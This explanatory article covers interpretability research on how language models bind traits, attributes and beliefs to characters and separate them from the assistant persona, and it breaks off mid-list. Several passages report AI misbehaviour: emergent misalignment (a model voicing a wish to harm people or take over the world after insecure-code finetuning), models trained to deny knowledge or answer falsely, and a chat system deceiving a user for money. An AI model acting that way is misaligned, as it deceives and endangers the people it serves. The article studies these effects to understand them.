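# How language models bind traits to characters and to the assistant

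## What does it mean for a model to attach a trait to a character?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Much of that text is about people, so a model that predicts it well has to keep track of real and invented characters and how each tends to behave. A trait is a character's lasting disposition, preference, belief or habit. Binding is the internal link a model uses to record which trait or other attribute belongs to whom. Chat models such as Claude and ChatGPT speak by default as a character of their own, the assistant, which developers train to be helpful and honest. When such a model writes about a cruel person, it must represent cruelty, but the assistant should stay kind. Binding is an obvious candidate for how the model keeps that person's cruelty separate from the assistant.

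Suppose a user asks a chat model for a short story about two market traders, Mara, who lies to her customers, and Tom, who is honest with his. The model writes the story, and the user then asks for the capital of France. The assistant should answer "Paris". Writing the story and then answering correctly requires the model to do four things that are easy to confuse. It needs the concept of lying to write Mara's character. It has to attach the lying to Mara, or Tom may start lying halfway through. It has to track who is speaking, because the same network produces Mara's dialogue, the narrator's prose and the assistant's reply as one stream of text. And it has to determine what the assistant does next, which should not depend on Mara's habits.

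A model depicts lying when it produces or processes text in which a character lies, and enacts lying when it lies as the assistant, to a user or in the course of a task. The distinction is harder to see when the user asks the model to speak as Mara. Mara is then the persona, the character the model is currently speaking as, and the model writes her lies in the first person, in the same words a dishonest assistant might use. This is still depiction as long as the lying is Mara's and stops when the role ends. Models can hold a role quite loosely. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), models playing personas from past eras often retracted a persona's false belief when challenged but stayed in character. Depiction can still do harm. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) point out in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a user whom a chat system tricks into sending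 real money gets little comfort from learning that the system was only playing a part.

### What goes on inside the model

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces both the story and the answer about France.

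A model turns input into output through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer computes an activation, a vector of numbers, that builds on the activations of the layer below. Attention is the part of a layer that lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens. If "she" appears near the end of the story, the model can use attention to retrieve what it computed at "Mara". Only training changes the weights, the numbers that govern these computations, so they stay fixed during a conversation.

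In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of mostly human writing, producing a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, largely by adjusting the weights until the assistant's replies match what the developer wants. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

To read a property off activations, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier. For example, they can fit a direction w so that w · h is higher for activations h from passages in which the speaker lies than for those from passages in which the speaker is truthful. A working probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the activations. In steering, they replace h with h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength, and look for changes in the model's behaviour.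 In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, they can run the model on the Mara story and on a version in which Tom is the liar, copy the activations at "Mara" from the second run into the first, and ask who lied. If the answer changes, the copied activations carried at least part of the record of which character has the trait. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which are trained to decompose activations into many directions, or features, that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

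In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied several of these methods to Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left one vector per emotion. Then they had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The vectors came from stories about invented people, but they also changed the assistant's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector at an activity's tokens raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

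The same emotion vectors are not tied to particular characters in this model. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, and that they do not by themselves keep a running record of any character's state, including the assistant's. The model can recover such a record by attending back to earlier tokens. Whatever keeps the assistant from taking on a character's hostility must therefore come from something other than the concept of hostility.

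### The assistant as a character

The case for treating the assistant as a character starts from a simple way to build a chat system. A developer gives a base model a hidden preamble before the user's words, with a description of a helpful AI and some sample dialogue. The model continues the script in the way its training text makes most plausible, so the reply is roughly what someone who fitted the description would say. Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play. In their example, the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because that answer keeps a knowledgeable assistant in character.

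On their account, the model is never fixed on one character. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never picked one. Similarly, a range of characters is consistent with the dialogue so far, and each new line narrows or shifts that range. Mara could do damage this way because the opening description of the assistant is short, and the conversation that follows can extend or overwrite it.

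A false answer from the assistant after the story would not by itself show that Mara's trait had transferred to it. Shanahan and colleagues propose using behaviour to distinguish such cases. A model that is making things up gives widely varying answers when the user regenerates the reply many times. A model that is playing an honest character but has wrong information in its weights gives much the same false answer each time. A model that is playing a deceiver may be just as consistent, but asking it in other contexts is likely to expose the deception, because an effective deceiver fits the lie to what each listener knows. Their argument concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how well the role-play metaphor applies after finetuning by reinforcement learning.

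Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, carry the idea over to chat models after post-training. The formal statement, in the forum version of their post, *the persona selection model*, holds that pretraining teaches a distribution over characters and, with it, a set of hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each post-training example, an input x with a reply y, then works as evidence. Hypotheses under which the assistant would say y gain weight and the others lose it. In symbols this is Bayes' rule, with c standing for a candidate character:

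P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can keep shifting it. The theory allows that post-training teaches new skills, that the model sometimes drops out of character altogether, and that some of the model's behaviour may come from something other than the assistant's character.

The evidence for the theory that matters most for binding is that models reuse the same features for the assistant and for people in stories. A feature for holding back one's true thoughts is active both when Claude Opus 4.5 fails to reveal information it has and on stories about characters who conceal what they think. Adding features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm to a model's activations produces those behaviours in the assistant. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would make reuse look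 more common than it is. But if lying works like concealment, the feature that helps the model write Mara could also make the assistant lie, and the model needs a record of who has the trait or who is speaking to keep Mara's lying out of the assistant's reply.

### Rival readings

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the assistant's character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", named after a monster in horror fiction, that has its own goals and uses the assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation. It has no goals, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters in the simulation. A middle view includes a router, a fairly crude learned mechanism that selects which character speaks. There might also be an actor, a further human-like character who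 plays the assistant, or an implicit author with a plot in mind.

These views differ on where a lie comes from. In an example from the same post, a model has learned two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The training might make Alice a liar, or it might teach the model to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads the user although neither character is dishonest, and an accurate record of each character's honesty would not reveal the switch.

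One experiment in the post is evidence against the view that a chat model is still a pure predictor of text. The researchers wrote a message in the user's voice that promised a maths problem about dice if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, with the sides swapped in half of them, the chat model favoured the task that the assistant prefers, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. Because the text was part of the user's turn, Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, though they note that the shoggoth and author views can also explain the result. In a short forum note, Dumas similarly suggests that the assistant's persona steers the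 text towards the outcome it prefers. This leak runs in the opposite direction from the one feared with Mara, but it is evidence that this model does not fully separate one speaker's traits from another's.

The philosopher David Chalmers objects to describing the assistant as role-play. The forum essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes his view that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant", along with a reply from Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model. Lindsey asks what would make the assistant different from other characters. The same network can continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth, and it seems odd to say that the network realizes Kennedy.

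The essay's answer is contact with reality. An assistant that acts in the world meets users, code interpreters and memory files, which is what an AI would expect to meet, whereas a Kennedy character in the same position would find that nothing fits his expectations. Training that exposes the model to the results of its actions should therefore favour an accurate self-description. The essay acknowledges that interpretability work has found no clear signal separating the two characters, but argues that current methods probably would not find one. A commenter objects that a network could model its own situation accurately and still write a Kennedy who lacks that understanding. The essay also predicts that heavy training on coding tasks would be hard to reconcile with a Kennedy self-model, but presents this only as a thought experiment. *The Artificial Self*, a longer treatment of the same theme,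 claims that self-models cause behaviour. If so, what a model records about the assistant should drive its behaviour in a way that its record of Mara does not.

### Four conditions

None of these readings settles whether binding provides the protection. The hypothesis that it does amounts to four conditions, which experiments can test separately.

1. The model records the owner of each trait. After the story, something in its activations should link lying to Mara and honesty to Tom, perhaps through a binding ID, an abstract tag that an entity and its attribute share.
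2. The model can tell the assistant apart from other owners. "Mara lies" and "the assistant lies" should be different states inside the network, and the difference should hold up when the model speaks as Mara.
3. The model uses that record when it chooses what the assistant does. Editing the record, by patching for example, should change the assistant's conduct in the matching way.
4. Training on a character's conduct changes behaviour only when the model is playing that character. A model finetuned on Mara's lies should lie as Mara and at no other time.

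A model could correctly represent which characters in a story lie and still lie to the user. This could happen, for example, if a run of false sentences makes another false sentence more likely regardless of who speaks next. A probe that decodes "Mara lies" from the model's activations would not detect this effect.

### Binding in a text and binding in training

The model stores what it infers about Mara while writing the story in its activations. A new conversation starts without them, so Mara can be honest there. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly ties the entity a user talks to, a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, to the memory thread of a conversation rather than to the abstract model. Traits learned in training are instead stored in the weights, so they carry over to every later conversation.

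A model's weights can store a link between a name and a trait. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training data included no examples of Pangolin doing this, yet the model replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin. The fourth condition also requires that the model not carry this trait over when it speaks as anyone else.

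A model that binds traits to the right characters within a text may not do so when it learns a trait in training. Within a text, the names are on the page, and attention can look up which character has the trait. Training instead adjusts the weights to make the training tokens more probable. If those tokens are Mara's lies, the adjustment can either make Mara lie or make every speaker slightly more prone to lie. The training objective does not penalise the broader change unless the data also include honest speakers.

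Emergent misalignment, the best-known case of a change that spreads, is broad misbehaviour that appears after finetuning on narrow harmful data. In the standard example, researchers finetune a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and the model then expresses a desire to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. Such replies are rare, but more common than before the finetuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the misbehaviour is uneven across evaluation questions.

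The persona selection model explains this by noting that the insecure code appears in the assistant's own turns, so training counts it as evidence about the assistant, and malice is one trait that would explain it. A commenter on *the persona selection model* objects that the theory could have explained the opposite finding just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean well, so a model that stayed benign would also have seemed to confirm the theory. The reply in the paper's defence is that the training examples look egregious, since about a sixth of them open file permissions to everyone without being asked, and that the theory only needs malice to become more likely than it was. The commenter is right that predictions made in advance would count for more. Inoculation prompting is stronger evidence than the original finding because it holds the code fixed. When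 researchers train on the same insecure code but rewrite the user's message to ask for it, the broad misbehaviour does not appear.

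## How does a model record which attribute belongs to which entity?

The first of the four conditions is that a model records the owner of each trait. Most of the evidence comes from attributes such as the city a person lives in or the box that holds an object. These are simpler than traits because they usually take one word to state, and a question about them has one right answer. Researchers have revised their explanation of how models record such attributes twice since 2023. In the first version, a person and an attribute share an abstract tag. In 2024, researchers tied the tag to the order in which a text mentions things. In the 2025 version, models use a mixture of three mechanisms, only one of which depends on order.

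### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that place two people in the capitals of two countries. The model then has to say which city one of them lives in. Because the pairing is new in each text, the activations must carry the answer. The main experiments used LLaMA-30b, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it works in four steps:

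1. The model gives each pair an abstract tag, the binding ID. The first pair gets tag 0 and the second gets tag 1, whatever the names and places are.
2. At the person's name, it computes an activation that encodes both the name and the tag.
3. At the place, it computes an activation that encodes both the place and the tag.
4. When a question names a person, it finds the place with the same tag and answers with that.

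The binding function Γ_E(e, k) gives the activation at entity e with tag k, and the binding function Γ_A(a, k) gives the activation at attribute a with tag k. Under the hypothesis, nothing else in these activations affects the answer.

In the text "Mara lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome," the four activations are Γ_E(Mara, 0), Γ_A(Paris, 0), Γ_E(Tom, 1) and Γ_A(Rome, 1). When asked about Tom, the model retrieves the place with tag 1, which is Rome. In a second text, "Anna lives in Cairo. Paul lives in Lima," Anna and Cairo also have tag 0, so an experimenter can copy their activations over those of Mara and Paris without changing the tags. The hypothesis predicts a definite result for each such change.

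| Change to the activations | Where does Mara live? | Where does Tom live? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Rome |
| Replace "Paris" with "Cairo" | Cairo | Rome |
| Replace "Mara" with "Anna" | No clear answer (Anna now lives in Paris) | Rome |
| Replace both | No clear answer (Anna now lives in Cairo) | Rome |
| Exchange the positions of "Paris" and "Rome" | Paris | Rome |
| Exchange the tags of "Paris" and "Rome" | Rome | Paris |
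| Exchange the tags of the cities and of the names | Paris | Rome |

The three replacements test what Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability, the idea that all the information the model needs about a person or place is stored at its own token. They froze the activations at the other names and places so that a change at one could not affect later ones. The results matched the predictions. When they replaced the first place, the model gave the new place for the first person, and its answer for the second person stayed the same. When they replaced both the first person and the first place, the model's answers about the original person were spread roughly evenly. In practice, the token right after a name also carried some of the binding, so they copied both tokens together.

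Swapping positions tests whether the model finds a place by its tag or by its position in the text. LLaMA brings in position when attention compares two tokens and does not store it in the activation itself, so Feng and Steinhardt could change an activation's apparent position without changing its contents. They moved the two names past each other step by step, then did the same with the two places. Moving the names hardly changed the answers. When they moved the places, whichever place came later became slightly more likely as the answer, no matter which person the question was about. Because this drift did not depend on the person, they treat it as a general bias and not as part of the binding.

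To exchange the tags themselves, they needed to separate tag from content. They guessed that the binding functions simply add the two:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

If so, the average activation at the second place mentioned minus the average at the first should equal b_A(1) − b_A(0), because the parts that represent particular places cancel out. They estimated this difference from 500 samples. Adding it to the activation at "Paris" and subtracting it from the activation at "Rome" should bind Paris to Tom and Rome to Mara without changing which city each activation represents.

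Scored against the original text, the unmodified model was 99% accurate about the first person and 100% about the second. Swapping the places' tags cut accuracy to 0% and 3%, and swapping the names' tags cut it to 0% and 1%. Swapping both restored it to 97% and 99%, since the two swaps cancel. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also transferred between different kinds of text. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other texts. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from texts about favourite foods, and 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes, where chance is 33%. Tags from texts that list all the names before all the countries gave 87%, so the tag does more than mark words that share a sentence. Points between two tags, or beyond them, often worked as tags too. But when the tags of two pairs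 were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs.

Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and the interventions worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task that lists the options before the question. A finetuned model stored each option's letter directly in the activations at the end of the option's text, instead of linking the letter to the text through a shared binding ID.

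### Order of mention

The binding ID was defined abstractly, without specifying what information it contains. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that much of this information is order of mention. Their texts listed seven objects in seven lettered boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to Llama2-7B's activations at the box letters. In the middle layers, one direction ordered the boxes from first-mentioned to last-mentioned, regardless of their letters.

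They then pushed the activation for Box Z along that direction and asked the model what the box contained. Over six steps, the answer changed from coffee to the stone, then the map, the map again, the string, the watch and the meat. The model skipped the coat, which was fourth in the list. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order takes up a stretch of the direction, and a step of fixed size can stay within one stretch or jump over the next. They found the same pattern in several other open models.

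This doesn't contradict position independence, because order of mention is different from position. Adding a few filler words at the start of a text shifts the position of every token, but Mara is still mentioned first and Tom second. The model encodes this order in its activations as it processes the text, so moving those activations afterwards, as Feng and Steinhardt did, doesn't change the order they encode.

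When each person in a text has several attributes, a single order number is not enough. Mara might come from Porto and live in Paris, while Tom comes from Turin and lives in Rome. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that the activation at each attribute encodes two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. "Rome" would be at person 2, relation 2. Plotted along two directions, the attributes form a rough grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

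To test whether the models use the grid, researchers moved an attribute's activation around it and measured how highly the model scored that attribute as an answer. The score was highest inside the cell that matched the question and fell off smoothly outside it. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions lowered accuracy sharply, but random directions had little or no effect. The results held for Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on multi-sentence texts in five subject areas. Such a grid would let a model record that one character is a trader, lives in Paris and tells lies, without a separate system for each trait.

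### Three ways to find the answer

Tags based on order work well when a text has two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone does not explain the models' answers well. They identified three mechanisms that work together. Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves.

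The positional mechanism determines that the question concerns the fourth group and retrieves that group's item. The lexical mechanism finds the group containing the word "Tim" and retrieves the item in it. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer from "tea" back to "tea".

The model needs the reflexive mechanism when a question gives the attribute and asks for the entity, as in "Who loves tea?" Attention can only draw on earlier tokens, so the model cannot store a record of tea at "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the text. It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the "tea" token. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves that pointer and follows it to "Tim".

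All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so the experimenters had to make them disagree. They wrote a second text with the same words in new pairs: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. This time the question was what Ann loves. They ran the model on this text and copied its activation at the last token, just before it retrieves an answer, into the run on the first text. The answer to the first question then showed which mechanism was at work:

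- "Jam" indicates the positional mechanism. Ann is second in the new text, and the second item in the original is jam.
- "Ale" indicates the lexical mechanism, because Ann loves ale in the original.
- "Pie" indicates the reflexive mechanism, because the copied pointer leads to pie.
- "Tea" means that the copying had no effect.

In this design, "pie" is also the correct answer to the second question, so the activation might have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", a word that does not occur in the first. Copying the activation at the same layer no longer produced the second text's answer, but copying it one layer later did. So at the earlier layer the activation held a pointer, which works only if the text contains something for it to point to.

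They ran two tasks on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and all ten of their tasks on two of the models. The pattern was similar across models and tasks. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last groups. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B, the model they studied most closely. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first.

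The positional signal blurs in the middle of a long list because the model's activations for neighbouring groups are too similar. A simple classifier could use the activations to distinguish the first and last groups, but the middle groups overlapped, increasingly so as the list grew. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's observation that a model confuses pairs whose tags lie close together. When none of the three mechanisms predicted the model's answer, the answer often came from a group next to the one the positional mechanism indicated.

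Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a formula for the score Y of each group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is greatest towards the middle of the list. The other two terms each add a weight w to exactly one group. The formula was fitted to Gemma 2 2B's answers on a task about musicians. Its predictions averaged 0.95 for similarity to the model's own probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. A rule based only on exact position averaged 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 obtained by treating all groups as equally likely. Position still matters, because dropping the positional term from the full formula lowered the score to about 0.67.

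The 20% figure comes from runs in which the experimenters made the mechanisms conflict, so it is not an error rate. When they made the positional mechanism agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the expected answer. The risk of error is greater in long texts. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues put more filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal spread out further. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. If characters in a long story behave like these groups, a model that misplaces a trait should tend to assign it to someone mentioned close to the trait's owner.

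### How often models lose track

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many name-task pairs a model can hold. Each test listed names with a one-word task for each, added some distracting text and asked for one person's task. They recorded the number of pairs at which accuracy fell halfway from the model's single-pair score to chance (4%). Most models they measured closely scored 92% to 99% on a single pair, so they got about half the questions wrong at the halfway point.

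The median halfway point was 3 pairs for 17 models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 pairs for 12 newer models. Size did not help in the older Pythia family, which stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, the halfway point rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to at least 24 at 3 billion, but fell to 16 at 7 billion.

In a finer measurement of models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity instead grew roughly as the 0.82 power of size, so doubling the parameters raised it by about 77%. Newer training methods made no detectable difference once Ravulapalli and Chadha controlled for size, but this was a weak test because it included only three newer models. We can't infer much from any of these numbers about the limits of today's leading models, which are far larger. A more useful result for the assistant is that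 the OLMo 2 model had the same halfway point, 16 pairs, as a base model and after each stage of post-training, so on this coarse measure, turning a base model into a chat model neither improved nor damaged its binding.

Characters also change during a story, so the model's record of their attributes has to change too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model keeps a running inventory, using text that adds, removes and moves objects among seven boxes. At the last token before the answer, probes trained to predict which box held each mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. Probes trained to predict only whether an object was in the box under discussion were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model apparently gathers the facts about one box when a question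 requires them and doesn't keep a full inventory.

When a text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model marks the jar as removed, which makes "jar" a less likely answer for every box, not only Box 2. Tang and colleagues could also use the token for the box number to decode which box the jar had left. But the model did not use this correct, box-specific record to answer, since erasing it did not change the answer, while erasing the mark at "jar" did.

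The shortcut goes unnoticed as long as each object appears in only one box and never returns to it after leaving. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which the shortcut should fail and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it, and the question is about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
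| Two boxes each hold a pill, the text removes one, and the question is about the other box | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and puts it in another box, and the question is about that box | 62% | 1% |

Cancelling the mark at a single layer restored the missing object in 66% of the smaller model's failures and 59% of the larger model's on the first kind of text. A similar mistake with traits would be easy to miss. If a story says that Tom has given up lying, a model that marks "lying" as removed might then treat Mara, who still lies, as honest too. Tang and colleagues tested only objects in boxes, so this prediction still needs to be checked.

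### When the record is right and the answer is wrong

The removal result shows that a model's activations can contain correct information that its output doesn't reflect. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for such cases by reading the whole record directly from the activations. Their method should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) when the model processes a text about a nurse called Greg and a physicist called Laura.

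The method has two parts. The first is a set of ordinary probes for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each probe compares the activation at a token with a separate direction for each possible value, such as "nurse", and returns the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough. This produces a list of names and a list of attributes, but doesn't show which attributes belong to which name.

The second part of the method matches the list of attributes to the list of names. Feng and colleagues started with a text containing two pairs and moved the tags of both pairs to the midpoint between them, which reduced the model's answers to chance. They then added a small vector x to the first name and y to the first attribute, and subtracted the same vectors from the second pair. They measured F(x, y), the average probability that the model gave the right answers. F rises above 0.5 only when x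 and y work as matching tags, so the matrix of second derivatives, H = ∇x∇yF, shows which directions at a name go with which directions at an attribute. Swapping two names' activations along only the 50 strongest of the 5,120 directions was enough to swap their attributes. To decode a text, the method compares each attribute with each name along these 50 directions and assigns it to the most similar name.

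Feng and colleagues trained the probes on the chat model Tulu-2-13b with simple template sentences about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. They tested the probes on short stories containing the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact. The scores below give the overlap between the decoded facts and the true ones, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

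| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories after the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model finetuned to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

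The instruction to answer the opposite made the model's answers less accurate but barely changed the probes' output. The finetuned model gave no correct answers in Spanish, yet the probes still recovered most of the facts. The probes scored lower on a stricter test, which counts a text only if all six facts are right. On ordinary stories they passed this test 55% of the time, compared with 93% for asking the model, and on the finetuned model they passed it 9% of the time. The method also could not clearly distinguish a third person from the second.

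In a further test, Feng and colleagues wrote texts that stated the gender of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the probes were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, though the probes were much less biased. The model's internal record of which gender went with which job was therefore already partly biased before it answered. This bias may affect traits more than cities, because people have firm expectations about which kinds of people are cruel, timid or dishonest.

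The third condition is that the model uses its record when it chooses what the assistant does. The swap experiments partly support this, because moving a tag changes what the model says about the people in a text. Moving a tag also affects further reasoning. In a harder version of the capitals task, Feng and Steinhardt added that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and asked which colour someone likes. LLaMA-65b was right 73% of the time about the first person and 79% about the second. Exchanging the tags of only the names or only the places cut accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both restored it to 71% and 77%.

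The probe results show that a correct record does not guarantee a correct answer. A model told to answer the opposite may well use the record to determine which answer to avoid. How the model uses the record depends on the instruction and, in the finetuned model, on training. An accurate record of Mara's lying would therefore not be enough to keep the assistant honest.

These experiments don't test the assistant's own conduct, since every question in them is about someone or something in the text. A direct test would move the trait of lying from one character, Mara, to another, Tom, and then ask for the capital of France. If binding keeps a character's traits from affecting the assistant's answers, the answer should stay "Paris". If the model also has a tag for the assistant, moving the trait to the assistant should make a false answer more likely.

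### From cities to personality traits

Traits could be harder to bind than cities and jobs, partly because a trait is rarely stated in a single word. A story may show Mara selling glass as crystal without ever calling her a liar. The nearest case in Feng and Steinhardt's work is a task where the model has to infer each person's occupation from a sentence-long biography. Replacing the name's activations worked as it had with cities, but replacing the attribute's did not. They attribute the failure to their method, which copied only the first token of a description many tokens long. Tags taken from the biographies also performed worst when transferred to the capitals task, with 47% accuracy compared with 88% for that task's own tags.

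Personality seems to be spread out in a similar way. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to personality in descriptions of behaviour. Some features were active across several relevant words, such as expressions of compassion in the case of agreeableness. Others peaked at the end of a clause, as the conscientiousness feature often did, which suggests that they respond to the meaning of the whole clause. To move a trait from Mara to Tom, an experimenter may therefore have to edit a whole phrase or find the token where the model summarises it.

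A model's concept of a trait appears to be separable from any particular owner, as binding requires. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) extracted directions for 220 traits, with and without the names of well-known characters in the prompts, and compared the relationships between traits in the model with those in human judgements. The correlation was 0.775 with names and 0.635 without them, so the model represents much of what a trait means even without the names. This result concerns the content of a trait, and an experiment on binding would still have to show how the model attaches the trait to one person in a text and not to another.

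Traits are also less exclusive than the attributes in most of the experiments on cities and boxes, where each attribute belongs to exactly one entity. Half the traders in a market may lie, for example. Tang and colleagues' test with two pills suggests that models may have trouble with shared traits, because they did badly when two boxes held the same thing and only one of them changed. Traits also come in degrees and can depend on the situation. Mara may lie to customers but never to her sister, and a grid of people and relations could represent this only if it had a separate cell for each kind of listener.

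*Many Are My Names* (2026) comes closer to addressing whether a model separates the assistant from the people it writes about. It used sparse autoencoders to compare a model speaking as the assistant, playing a role and writing a story. Features for the assistant's habits, such as offering help and reassurance, also affected the roles it played, but not the characters in its stories. This evidence concerns the assistant's own traits, so it leaves open whether the model keeps Mara's traits apart from Tom's, and whether her lying in a story can carry over to the assistant.

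## How does it track what a character believes?

A character's belief is harder to record than their city or job because it can contradict the rest of the text. Suppose Mara sells a customer a glass vase and says it is crystal. The model has to record that the vase is glass, that Mara knows this, and that the customer believes it is crystal. If the model treated the customer's belief as a fact, it might write a page later that the vase is crystal. If it lost the belief, the customer would have no reason to pay a high price for glass.

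Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks. In the best-known task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, although the marble is no longer there. Language models can pass such tests, but many versions of the story appear in their training data, so a right answer doesn't show how the model got it.

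### Lookbacks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the computation from the story to the answer. They wrote CausalToM, a dataset of short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the researchers instructed the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no way of knowing what is inside one.

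The researchers studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct most closely and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three answered at least 88% of the questions correctly, whether or not the story included sentences specifying who could see whom. Smaller models mostly did worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% correctly without those sentences and 31% with them.

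A lookback is a way to fetch information that the model stored at an earlier token. The model makes two copies of a short reference, such as "second character". One copy, the address, sits beside the stored information, or payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model needs the payload. Attention then matches the pointer to the address. If r_t is the activation at the later token and r_s the activation at the earlier one, the attention from t to s is

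α(t→s) ∝ exp((W_Q r_t) · (W_K r_s) / √d)

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is the length of the vectors they produce. The value is high when r_t contains a pointer and r_s contains the matching address, and attention then copies the payload to the later token.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers in four steps:

1. It tags each character, container and drink with its order of mention, the kind of tag that Dai and colleagues described. Bob, the bottle and beer are first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
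2. At "coffee", it stores copies of the tags for Carla and the cup, next to the tag for coffee itself.
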